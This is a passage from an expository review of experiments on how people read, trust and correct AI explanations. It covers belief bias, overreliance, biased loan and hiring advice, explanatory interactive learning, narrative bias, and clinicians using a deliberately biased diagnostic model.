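People can accept or reject an explanation they understand for reasons unrelated to how well it describes the model. They may already agree with the answer, or earn more by not asking questions. This matters because many organisations rely on a person to catch a biased model's mistakes. To do that, the person has to read the explanation, recognise the bias and then decide differently, and experiments have found failures at each step.

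### Belief bias in the simulation task

Psychologists first studied belief bias with short logical arguments. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, give two examples. In the first, all birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly. The second replaces birds with cats. Both arguments are valid, because each conclusion follows from its premises, but people are more likely to call the one about birds invalid because they know that birds can fly. Time pressure makes belief bias worse, so the bias probably affects online workers, who earn more per hour by working quickly.

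Researchers use the simulation task to test whether an explanation helps people predict a model's output. Belief bias can distort the results, because a person can predict well without the explanation if the model usually gives the answer she would give herself. For example, if she and the model are each correct 90% of the time, she can ignore the explanation, always give her own answer, and still match the model on at least 80% of the questions.

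González and colleagues therefore added a model whose answers nobody would expect. The task was to answer a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. They trained a good model normally and trained a bad one to select the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage. They also made versions of the passages with an added sentence that distracts models but not people.

The study included 123 online workers. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the ten words with the highest attributions, computed with either plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. After each guess at the model's answer, workers saw the real answer and could learn from it. The table gives the percentage of guesses that matched the model's answer, excluding each worker's first 15 examples as practice.

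| Explanation | Good model | Good model, distractors | Bad model | Bad model, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 38 | 16 | 12 |
| Plain gradients | 79 | 49 | 69 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 84 | 52 | 58 | 63 |

Integrated Gradients did better with the good model, but plain gradients did better with the bad one, by a statistically significant 11 points. Most earlier studies tested only good models, and a researcher who did the same here would have recommended the method that helped less when the model behaved strangely.

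Without explanations, people predicted that the bad model would give the correct answer 48% of the time and predicted its actual answer only 16% of the time, even though they kept seeing its answers. Explanations reduced this reliance on prior belief but did not always remove it. With plain gradients and distractors, people still predicted the correct answer more often than the good model's actual answer (60% against 49%).

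The good model was easier to predict than the bad one, but people still predicted it correctly only 45% of the time, so prior belief alone was not enough to do well on this task. The gains from explanations may also overstate how much people understood, because the researchers computed the attributions for the start and end of the model's answer, so the highlighted words could include the answer itself.

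In a second experiment, 48 people saw explanations from two models side by side and chose the model that would work better on new questions. When one model was good and the other absurdly bad, they chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with Integrated Gradients. When the weaker model was mediocre, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but 52% with Integrated Gradients, which is about chance. In half of the comments on the Integrated Gradients explanations, people complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that these explanations may have been more faithful, in which case they might have been more useful to an engineer.

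Researchers can also control for belief bias by using material that nobody has beliefs about. *TWO4TWO* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) presents software that draws two invented animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their arms. A researcher can plant a bias, for example by making one animal blue more often than the other. In a test, 30 people looked at pictures sorted by a classifier's score, with no other explanation. Most (83%) worked out that the classifier used the arms, but only 43% noticed that it also used colour and 47% that it used rotation. An explanation method would have to beat these figures to show that it helps. Like the neutral labels in the CoAX studies, though, invented material can't show how people with strong prior beliefs would respond.

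### The dispute over plausibility

If readers judge explanations by what they already believe, high ratings may only show that an explanation fits those beliefs. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that developers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. The argument assumes that the methods are already reasonably faithful, so it is more than a complaint about invented explanations. It addresses three common reasons for wanting plausible explanations:

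- **Understanding.** A plausible explanation may be easy to understand, but so may an implausible one. A radiologist has no trouble understanding a map that highlights the hospital's token.
- **Transparency.** Two radiologists may disagree about whether the same map looks sensible. Their opinions don't change how much it reveals about the classifier.
- **Trust.** A plausible explanation makes people trust a particular decision more, even if the decision is wrong. If they later discover such mistakes, they may lose trust in the whole system.

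The best argument for plausibility is that readers need explanations they can understand and check. A radiologist can compare the scan classifier's map with what she knows about lungs, so a highlighted token will look wrong to her. Even according to the paper, plausible explanations can improve understanding.

This kind of check works only if explanations look worse when the model is wrong. Suppose the classifier is right on 80 of 100 scans, and its map looks sensible on 72 of those 80 and on 6 of the 20 it gets wrong. When the map looks sensible, the classifier is right on 72 of 78 scans (92%). When the map looks odd, it is right on only 8 of 22 (36%), so the radiologist knows which scans to examine again.

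Now suppose the developer switches to a method whose maps look sensible on 95% of scans, whether the classifier is right or wrong. Average plausibility rises from 78% to 95%. But when a map looks sensible, the classifier is now right 76 times out of 95, which is 80%, the same as with no map, so the radiologist can no longer use the maps to check the classifier.

A reader can therefore reasonably judge a model by how plausible its explanations are, but a developer may be wrong to choose an explanation method that way. The paper proposes that developers measure how closely plausibility tracks the quality of the decisions. That is a better target, but it may be hard to reach. Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray maps looked sensible even for many false alarms.

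### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Studies of advice measure at least three outcomes: stated trust (what people report in a questionnaire), agreement (how often they follow the advice), and accuracy (how often their final decision is right). An explanation can affect one of these without affecting the others.

For yes-or-no decisions, the link between agreement and accuracy is simple. Let $d_r$ be the share of cases in which the advice is right and the person's own answer is wrong, and $d_w$ the share in which the advice is wrong and her answer is right. Let $s_r$ and $s_w$ be how often she switches to the advice in each situation. If she never abandons an answer that the advice supports, the advice changes her accuracy by

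$$s_r d_r - s_w d_w$$

Suppose the advice contradicts a person's own answer in 30 of 100 cases and is right in 20 of those 30. If she switches half the time, whether the advice is right or wrong, she gains 10 correct answers and loses 5. If a persuasive explanation makes her switch 80% of the time in both situations, she gains 16 and loses 8. Her accuracy improves because the advice was usually better than her own judgement in these cases, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad, and her overreliance rises from 5 cases to 8. If the advice had been right in only 10 of the 30 cases, the same explanation would have lowered her accuracy.

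Accuracy also doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes fall mainly on one group of people, so studies of biased advice need a separate measure of fairness.

### What remains after biased advice stops

Biased advice might affect people's judgement even after they stop receiving it. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested this with a hiring task. Participants saw 60 pairs of job candidates and chose one candidate from each pair. They chose alone for the first 20 pairs, with a recommendation for the next 20, and alone again for the last 20. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. In 14 of every 20 pairs, one candidate was a man and the other a woman.

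For these mixed pairs, the supposed AI assistant always recommended the woman to some participants and always recommended the man to the others. Some participants in each group also received a counterfactual explanation, such as that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if her education score had been higher. These explanations were plausible but false. They never mentioned gender, the real reason for the recommendation, and a higher score would not have changed which candidate the assistant recommended.

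Kuhl and Bush had 294 participants after removing people with suspect responses. Participants followed the recommendations about 70% of the time. The explanations did not significantly change agreement or stated trust, and only eight participants reported noticing any systematic bias.

The explanations did seem to affect people's later choices. The researchers compared how often people chose the man before and after the advice, using pairs in which the man and the woman had equal total scores. People who had received only recommendations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had also received explanations shifted away from it. The interaction between explanations and the direction of the bias was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Kuhl and Bush give no effect size, but their test statistic implies that the interaction accounts for about 7% of the variation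 not explained by the other factors.

Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps because people sensed the bias without being fully aware of it. This is hard to confirm because so few people noticed the bias. The evidence for the reversal is also thin. Only 130 of the 294 people saw an equal pair both before and after the advice, so each person's shift is probably based on one or two decisions in each phase. The experiment had no comparison group with unbiased advice, and the researchers did not test whether each group's shift was significant on its own. They also measured the shift immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how long it lasts.

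Wang and colleagues found a different after-effect in another experiment, cited in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024). Explanations of a biased model made people's decisions less fair, even after the advice and explanations were removed. The two results suggest that explanations can affect later decisions, but they don't establish in which direction.

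### Noticing unfairness without correcting it

Kaufman and colleagues' study with loan charts showed that people can learn to see a model's bias and trust the model less, but it did not measure whether they then made fairer decisions. Goyal and colleagues measured this by having 350 people predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. Some participants saw profiles that listed each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and some of the universities were women's colleges. The university was a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic such as gender.

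Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature pushed the prediction towards on-time or late repayment. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's, which Goyal and colleagues call parity, was 0.67. Equal rates would give a parity of 1.

The charts made people more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the profiles listed gender, but had no significant effect when the profiles listed the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, so their decisions were less fair. This happened even among the participants who were better at recognising the bias.

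Participants' written comments suggest how the charts had this effect. Without charts, people judged universities by what they already knew, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. The charts gave some people a reason to adopt the model's view, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". People's decisions were still fairer on average than the model's, but people who saw charts corrected the model less than they would have without them.

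The charts also increased accuracy, but Goyal and colleagues estimated accuracy using data with a built-in gender bias. To imitate biased historical data, they had added gender to real loan records so that women were more likely to pay late. Someone could therefore score as more accurate by rejecting more women.

### Explanations that people barely read

People may also accept an explanation simply because one is given. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues used a nutrition app to compare real explanations with empty ones, which have the form of a reason but contain no information. People reported similar trust in both cases. This was a small lab study of stated trust, so it doesn't show whether an empty explanation would change anyone's decisions.

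In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident how little attention people pay to real explanations. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the system's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some participants saw no explanation, and the rest saw how much each feature influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

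In one round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside an explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because people who decided within two seconds were about as accurate as those who took much longer. In the case with the hidden instruction, the system always agreed with the participant's first choice, which gave people little reason to read on.

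Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a problem for oversight because when a person and a model make the same mistake, the person is unlikely to spend long on the explanation that could reveal it.

When the system disagreed with people's first choice, they switched to its answer 43% of the time. Text and bar charts made switching more common, although all three explanation formats contained the same information. Spillner and colleagues report that people were 6.5 times "as likely" to switch with text as with no explanation, but 6.5 is a ratio of odds. If 36% of people switched without an explanation, odds 6.5 times as high would mean that 79% switched with text, slightly more than twice the share. The estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from 2.0 to 21.7.

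The text mostly persuaded people without helping them judge the advice. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched 77% of the time when the system was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. For those with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance or test them statistically.

Across the whole study, advice raised people's accuracy from 65.5% on their first choice to 72.3% on their final one. But the system was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so people would have done about as well by always following it.

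### Explanations that people avoid

People may also avoid an explanation because it could reveal something they would rather not know. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers in decisions that affected real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. An AI system had rated one borrower low risk and another high risk. Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the ratings, and some could also choose whether to see the ratings at all. Some participants received a fixed bonus, while others received one only if the borrowers repaid.

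*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings. Only around half chose to see the explanation, though summaries differ on the exact share. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to want the ratings, but also more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference in avoidance was about ten percentage points when the study highlighted that the system might use race and gender.

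Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants who learn that the system marked down a borrower because of race must either knowingly follow a discriminatory recommendation or risk losing the bonus. They can avoid this choice by not looking at the explanation. To test whether people simply disliked extra information, Chan also ran a version without race and gender. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), replaces them with odd or even phone numbers. In this version, the difference in avoidance between the two bonus groups almost disappeared, which supports Chan's interpretation.

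Participants who saw an explanation revealing that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary of the study, puts the increase at 7.4 percentage points. Explanations had the opposite effect on decisions in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Chan's participants made one decision about real money, while Goyal's worked through a series of applicants with several bars to consider for each. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

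People also underestimate how useful explanations can be. In a separate experiment, Chan asked participants how much they would pay to learn why a system had rated a loan as high risk. The reason might have been a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if it showed that the system had marked the borrower down for the gap, participants would know the rating was probably too harsh. Instead, the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning. A lender could offer similar training, but it might not help with employees who avoid explanations for the sake of a bonus.

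### Remedies and their costs

One remedy for overreliance is to make people decide before they see the advice. Spillner and colleagues review three earlier tests of this approach. Buçinca and colleagues found that measures designed to make people think first reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Green and Chen found that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and an AI system. Fogliato and colleagues found that it made people less likely to agree with the system.

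The approach has two known drawbacks. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study liked these measures less than simple explanations, so an organisation might struggle to keep using them. People may also become attached to their first answer, a form of anchoring. In Spillner and colleagues' study, where everyone decided first, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. When their first choice was wrong and the system was right, they kept the wrong answer 52% of the time. Deciding first may therefore replace some overreliance with underreliance, and whether that improves accuracy depends on how often the advice is right when it disagrees with the person.

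Another remedy is to tell people about the model's bias. Between the two rounds of their experiment, Goyal and colleagues told every participant that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that decision-makers should keep this figure at or above 80%. Some of the participants who saw universities were also told which ones were associated with women.

Without the bar charts, learning about the bias had no significant effect on people's views or decisions. Learning about both the bias and the colleges made people more likely to recognise the unfairness, but did not make their decisions fairer. People who know that a model is biased may still not know which of its predictions to reverse.

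The disclosures worked better with the charts. When the model used universities, people who saw charts made fairer decisions after learning about the bias, whether or not they also learned about the universities. With both disclosures, their accuracy fell by about one percentage point, which is unsurprising because the accuracy measure partly rewarded following the bias. When the model used gender directly, people approved more women, but the improvement in parity was not statistically significant. Everyone received a disclosure before the second round, so practice might explain part of these changes. It seems unlikely to explain all of them, since people who learned only about the bias and had no charts did not change.

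People who had both charts and disclosures were more likely to recognise the unfairness than people who had only the model's predictions, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm the charts caused.

Some participants didn't accept that the bias was a problem. One wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". An organisation also can't disclose a bias until it has found it, and at that point it should usually fix the model. Goyal and colleagues note that this isn't always possible, for example when a company can use another firm's model but can't change it.

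## How people correct models through explanations

In the loan and hiring experiments, people could follow or reject a model's advice, but the model stayed the same. In explanatory interactive learning, people correct the model's explanations and the system retrains the model on those corrections. The model can therefore learn a person's mistake and repeat it on later cases.

### The loop, step by step

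Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built the loop on active learning, a method for training a model when labels are expensive. The system starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. Their program, CAIPI, then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an example from the pool, usually one for which the model's confidence is low.
2. The model predicts the label, and LIME produces an explanation of the prediction.
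3. A person checks both. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts of the input that should not count.
4. CAIPI turns her marks into new training examples, called counterexamples.
5. It adds these to the training data and retrains the model.

To make the counterexamples, CAIPI copies the input several times, replaces the marked part with random or alternative content and keeps the label. Suppose a radiologist marks the corner of a pneumonia scan that contains the hospital's token as irrelevant. CAIPI might make five copies with random pixels in that corner, all labelled "pneumonia". Training on these copies teaches the classifier that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the token.

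The same step multiplies her mistakes. If she also strikes out fluid beside the lung, thinking it irrelevant, CAIPI makes five more copies without the fluid and labels them "pneumonia" too. If the fluid was the only visible sign of disease, all five labels are wrong.

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on 70,000 pictures of clothing. As in Ross and colleagues' digit experiment, each picture had a corner patch that revealed the label only in training. A network trained without corrections scored 48% on the test. Adding one counterexample for each training picture raised the score to 82%, and adding more raised it slightly above the 85% achieved with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty. But the corrections came from a simulated person who never made a mistake or missed an irrelevant part. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, and suggest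 giving the counterexamples less weight in that case.

Even perfect corrections don't help every model. In another test, Teso and Kersting reused Ross and colleagues' tiny images, which can be classified using either of two rules. The simulated person corrected the explanations according to one of the rules. A classifier designed to use few features shifted towards that rule, but the corrections had little effect on a standard classifier, which could go on using both.

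Explanations also affect when a person thinks the model has learned enough. Seventeen students watched a model learn to recognise tiny images whose top two corners were white. In each of three sessions, the model made the same predictions, the first three wrong and the last two right. Without explanations, 6 of the 17 believed the model had learned the correct rule. When the explanations eventually highlighted the two corners, 11 believed it, and when they kept highlighting other pixels, only 2 did. The study was small and the students only watched, but when someone is actually training a model, this kind of impression could determine when they stop training it and start using it.

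### Narrative bias

The person in this loop sees only the examples that the program picks. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) argues that those examples can misrepresent the model's overall quality even if every explanation is accurate. The paper calls this narrative bias. It arises when the model has "unknown unknowns", kinds of input on which it is confidently wrong. A program that looks for inputs on which the model has low confidence will rarely pick them.

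One example uses 941 blue points and 100 red points on a flat surface. The red points form 25 small clusters in a five-by-five grid. A classifier trained on about ten points recognises the few red clusters it has examples of and confidently labels everything else blue. Active learning then picks points around the edges of the known clusters. The classifier improves there, so its predictions and explanations for those points look good, but it still mislabels the other red clusters.

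The scan classifier could do the same with scans from a portable machine. If it confidently labelled them all healthy, the program would seldom show one to the radiologist. After weeks of seeing sensible maps and correct diagnoses for scans from the other machines, she might conclude that the classifier was ready for use.

The same researchers' follow-up, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020), defines narrative bias as

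$$\text{NB} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(x_t) - R_T$$

where $L_t(x_t)$ is the model's loss on the example shown in round $t$, and $R_T$ is its expected loss over all inputs after $T$ rounds. If the classifier was wrong on 5% of the scans it showed and is wrong on 20% of all scans, the bias is −0.15, so it looks 15 points better than it is. In their experiments, Popordanoska and colleagues instead subtract the model's F1 score on test data from its F1 score on the examples shown, which makes the number positive when the model looks too good.

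By that measure, ordinary active learning usually made models look worse than they were. The bias was negative on 12 of 15 standard datasets, probably because the program picked difficult examples. The researchers then created unknown unknowns in each dataset by flipping the labels in 10 of 100 clusters and giving those points extra weight, and the bias became positive on all 15. Narrative bias therefore seems to require serious hidden errors. Its size is harder to judge because some of the reported values are far above 1, which is impossible for a plain difference between two F1 scores. The experiments also had no human participants, so they don't show how easily a real person would be misled.

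### Letting the person choose the examples

Popordanoska and colleagues propose a remedy called explanatory guided learning, in which the person chooses the examples. The program fits a simple summary to the whole model, such as 5 to 30 short rules. The person looks for a rule that seems wrong and supplies a case that contradicts it. The program then retrains the model and updates the rules. One rule from a model of hepatitis patients predicted death for people aged about 39 to 48 whose level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme measured in blood tests, was above 73. A doctor could question that rule without reading hundreds of patients' records.

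A summary leaves out some of the model's behaviour, which limits what the person can correct. Let $\rho$ be the largest share of cases on which any possible model disagrees with its own summary. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that if the person teaches the model until its summary matches the ideal model's summary, the model can still be wrong on up to $2\rho$ of cases. The bound is $2\rho$ because the trained model and the ideal model can each disagree with their summaries on up to $\rho$ of cases. If $\rho$ is 10%, the model could be wrong on 20% of cases even though its summary looks perfect. The fidelity audits found that summaries can also be less faithful for some groups of people than for others, so the errors a summary misses may fall mainly on one group.

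On the red and blue points, the remedy had an average F1 score of 0.70 over 100 rounds, compared with 0.52 for active learning based on low confidence and 0.47 for a method in which the person chose examples without seeing any explanation. It did not have such a large advantage on the other data. The remedy had the best or joint best F1 score on 15 of 30 datasets, counting the original and altered versions separately. It was clearly worse on some, such as a set of speech sounds on which it scored 0.63 and active learning scored 0.71.

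The remedy had the lowest bias score on every dataset, mostly because of how the researchers simulated the human supervisor. The simulated supervisor always supplied a case that the model got wrong, if one existed. The F1 score on those cases is therefore zero, and the bias score is the test score with a minus sign. The two scores have exactly the same magnitude on 11 of the 15 altered datasets.

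They also simulated people who pay less attention. If $m_i$ measures how badly rule $i$ performs, the supervisor picks that rule with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\theta m_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta m_j}}$$

where a larger $\theta$ means closer attention. With two rules that score 0.5 and 0.3, the supervisor picks the worse rule almost every time when $\theta$ is 100, 88% of the time when it is 10, and 55% of the time when it is 1. Less attention did little harm on two of the three datasets tested, and even improved the results on the third. But the inattentive supervisor still found a genuine mistake and labelled it correctly. A real person may misread a rule and "correct" something that was right.

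Reading a full set of rules also takes more effort than checking one prediction. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using ordinary active learning most of the time and showing the rules occasionally, or whenever new labels stop changing the model. Teso and colleagues describe another approach, FIND, which is a system for text models. It shows a word cloud for each feature the model has learned, based on all the training examples, and lets the person switch off features irrelevant to the task.

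### How giving feedback affects trust

People who can correct a model might trust it more, because they have some control over it, or less, because they spend their time on its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it. But Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* that asking users for feedback reduced their trust in the model.

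In one study, 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around faces. Some participants only said whether each result was right. Others also fixed the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. The researchers had prepared all the results in advance. Everyone saw 18 mistakes, but the timing of the mistakes varied, so that over three rounds the accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

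People who fixed the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even when it seemed to improve after their feedback. The difference in trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the mistakes better because they had put effort into fixing them.

The two groups differed in whether they fixed boxes and whether they believed the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* by adding two new groups to some of the original data, for a total of 107 people. Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect. Fixing boxes made people more likely to think that the system had got worse, but it did not significantly affect trust, and its effect on estimated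 accuracy was just short of significant. The paper's abstract still says that feedback lowered both trust and estimated accuracy.

In other experiments in the 2026 paper, some people corrected an explanation by changing which words were highlighted as evidence for a text's topic. Making corrections did not affect their trust or their estimates of accuracy. People in every group thought the system had improved, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues think feedback did no harm here because choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, while a misplaced face box is an obvious mistake. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this reason is uncertain. Overall, there is little evidence that correcting explanations lowers trust.

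### The disagreement over order effects

An order effect is a change in judgement caused only by the order in which people see things. Order effects could matter in this loop because the program sets the order. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw an AI system succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) attributes the first group's mistakes to positive first impressions. However, a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues found that the timing of the system's errors had no significant effect on trust.

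Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, point out that neither Nourani's study nor Honeycutt's closely resembled explanatory interactive learning. Nourani's participants chose what to inspect and could not correct the system. Honeycutt's study compared rounds rather than the order within a round, and measured trust only with questionnaires.

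Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly showed what had led a model to detect the face. They had six seconds to confirm or move the box, but could not resize it. Some boxes matched the face exactly, and the rest overlapped the correct position by 25% or missed it completely.

In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 images in a single session. The share of correct boxes was 60% overall, but depending on the group, it rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, stayed constant, or fell from 80% to 40%. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions. The share of correct boxes in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%. After a pretend update to the model, everyone saw the same second session, with 60% correct.

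The table gives the main results. Those for the second experiment come from its second session. Feedback accuracy is the share of the correct box that the participant's final box covered. Agreement is the share of the model's box that the participant's final box covered. Trust combines four ratings, each from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Model improves | Model stays constant | Model gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
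| One session: feedback accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| One session: agreement with wrong boxes on difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One session: trust | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| Two sessions: feedback accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Two sessions: agreement | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Two sessions: trust | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

The only clear order effect is in the second row. People who saw many mistakes early on were five percentage points less likely to go along with wrong boxes on difficult images. This small difference is in the same direction as Nourani's result. Order also had small effects on feedback accuracy for correct and wrong boxes, but Pesenti and colleagues warn that these may be noise. They found no order effect on agreement between sessions, and suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

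The three studies measured different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Pesenti's experiments are the best guide to simple corrections of this kind, and they give little cause for concern. However, most people can find a face without help, and order affected agreement only on the difficult images. A radiologist who is unsure whether a scan shows pneumonia may rely more on the impression she has already formed of the model.

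In a typical correction loop, the model starts out poor and improves. This sequence made people slightly more cautious in Pesenti's study. Narrative bias could reverse the sequence by showing people mostly examples the model already handles well. Randomising the order would deal with effects within a session, but dealing with effects between sessions would require different reviewers for each session.

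### How accurate the corrections are

The accuracy of the corrections matters more than their order. In the first experiment, participants' final boxes covered 80% of the correct area when the model's box was right and 69% when it was wrong; in the second, they covered 84% and 69%. All the boxes for an image were the same size, so a box that covered 69% of the correct area had 31% of its own area in the wrong place. An engineer who used such boxes as rationales would, on average, be training the model to use background in nearly a third of the marked area and to ignore nearly a third of the correct area.

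The average doesn't show what kind of mistakes people made. A box that is off by 17% of its width and 17% of its height covers about 69% of the correct area, because 0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.69. But the average would also be 69% if people placed 69 of 100 boxes perfectly and missed the face completely with the other 31. Slightly misplaced boxes might harm a model much less than boxes that contain no face.

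The figures also allow a rough estimate of whether the feedback was better than the model's own explanations. Of the 40 boxes in the first experiment, 24 were correct, 8 overlapped the correct position by 25% and 8 missed it, for an average overlap of 0.65. The participants' boxes averaged 0.76, so they were an improvement overall. But people raised the average for the wrong boxes from 0.125 to 0.69 while lowering it for the correct boxes from 1 to 0.80. If $p$ is the share of boxes that the model places correctly, the gains and losses cancel when

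$$p + 0.125(1-p) = 0.80p + 0.69(1-p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.74$. With a better model than that, feedback of this quality would make the explanations worse on average. This suggests that corrections could become harmful late in training, when most explanations are already good. The exact threshold wouldn't apply elsewhere, since people might behave differently with a better model, more time or clearer pictures. In the first experiment, feedback accuracy was 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on difficult ones.

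### Anchoring on the displayed explanation

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a value or answer already seen. Pesenti's participants placed their boxes more accurately when the model was right, as we would expect if the model's box anchored them. But some gap would appear even without anchoring, because confirming a correct box takes one click and gives a perfect overlap, while moving a box by hand is imprecise. To measure anchoring, the researchers would have needed another group that marked the faces without seeing the model's box.

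Time pressure may make anchoring worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, participants' estimates shifted towards the system's prediction, and shifted more under time pressure. These participants were responding to advice rather than correcting an explanation, but Pesenti's participants were also under time pressure, with six seconds for each image.

An explanation could anchor the label a person gives as well as the parts she marks. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) studies annotators who see the model's prediction and its explanation when they are asked for a label. One of its hypotheses is that the effect of explanations depends on whether the model is early or late in learning. It also considers differences between annotators, such as their knowledge of the task, experience with AI and how much they enjoy thinking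 hard.

The early stage is a particular concern because the model has learned little and its explanations may be very poor. Teso and Kersting warn that such explanations can draw people's attention to irrelevant parts of the input, and suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds. This would protect annotators from the worst explanations but delay the corrections that could stop a model from learning a shortcut.

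### From biased feedback to a biased model

The experiments that retrained models used simulated people, who made few or no mistakes. Pesenti's experiments and Honeycutt's face experiments collected feedback from real people, but the models were fictitious and learned nothing from it. These experiments with real people therefore measure errors in the feedback, but not how much those errors would harm a model.

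One way to directly test the harm caused by anchoring, as distinct from the ordinary imprecision of human marks, would be to randomly assign people to mark the evidence with or without first seeing the model's explanation. Researchers would train one copy of the model on each group's feedback, then add or remove the shortcut and compare how much each copy's predictions changed.

Asking more people helps with random errors but not with a bias they share. If ten radiologists misplace an outline in different directions, the area that most of them marked may still be about right. But if the same misleading map leads all ten to mark the wrong part of the lung, combining their outlines preserves the mistake.

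Some systems also check the feedback before learning from it. Teso and colleagues describe CINCER, which prompts a person to reconsider a label that looks suspicious given what the model has already learned. The label may look suspicious because of an earlier mistake in the training data, so CINCER also shows the training examples that most support the suspicion. The person can then correct the new label, the old ones or both. This could catch a slip by one radiologist, but a mistake the model has already learned from her would not look suspicious.

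## Evidence from professionals and from pooled studies

Most of the experiments on how people read and use explanations recruited online workers or students, who usually knew little about the subject and had little at stake. Professionals might do better because they know what a sensible reason looks like, or worse because they are busy and used to trusting their tools. Studies have found that clinicians and data scientists make many of the same errors, though experience reduces some of them.

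### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a randomised study of biased diagnostic advice, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

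The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, then one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model with a planted bias. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

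Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

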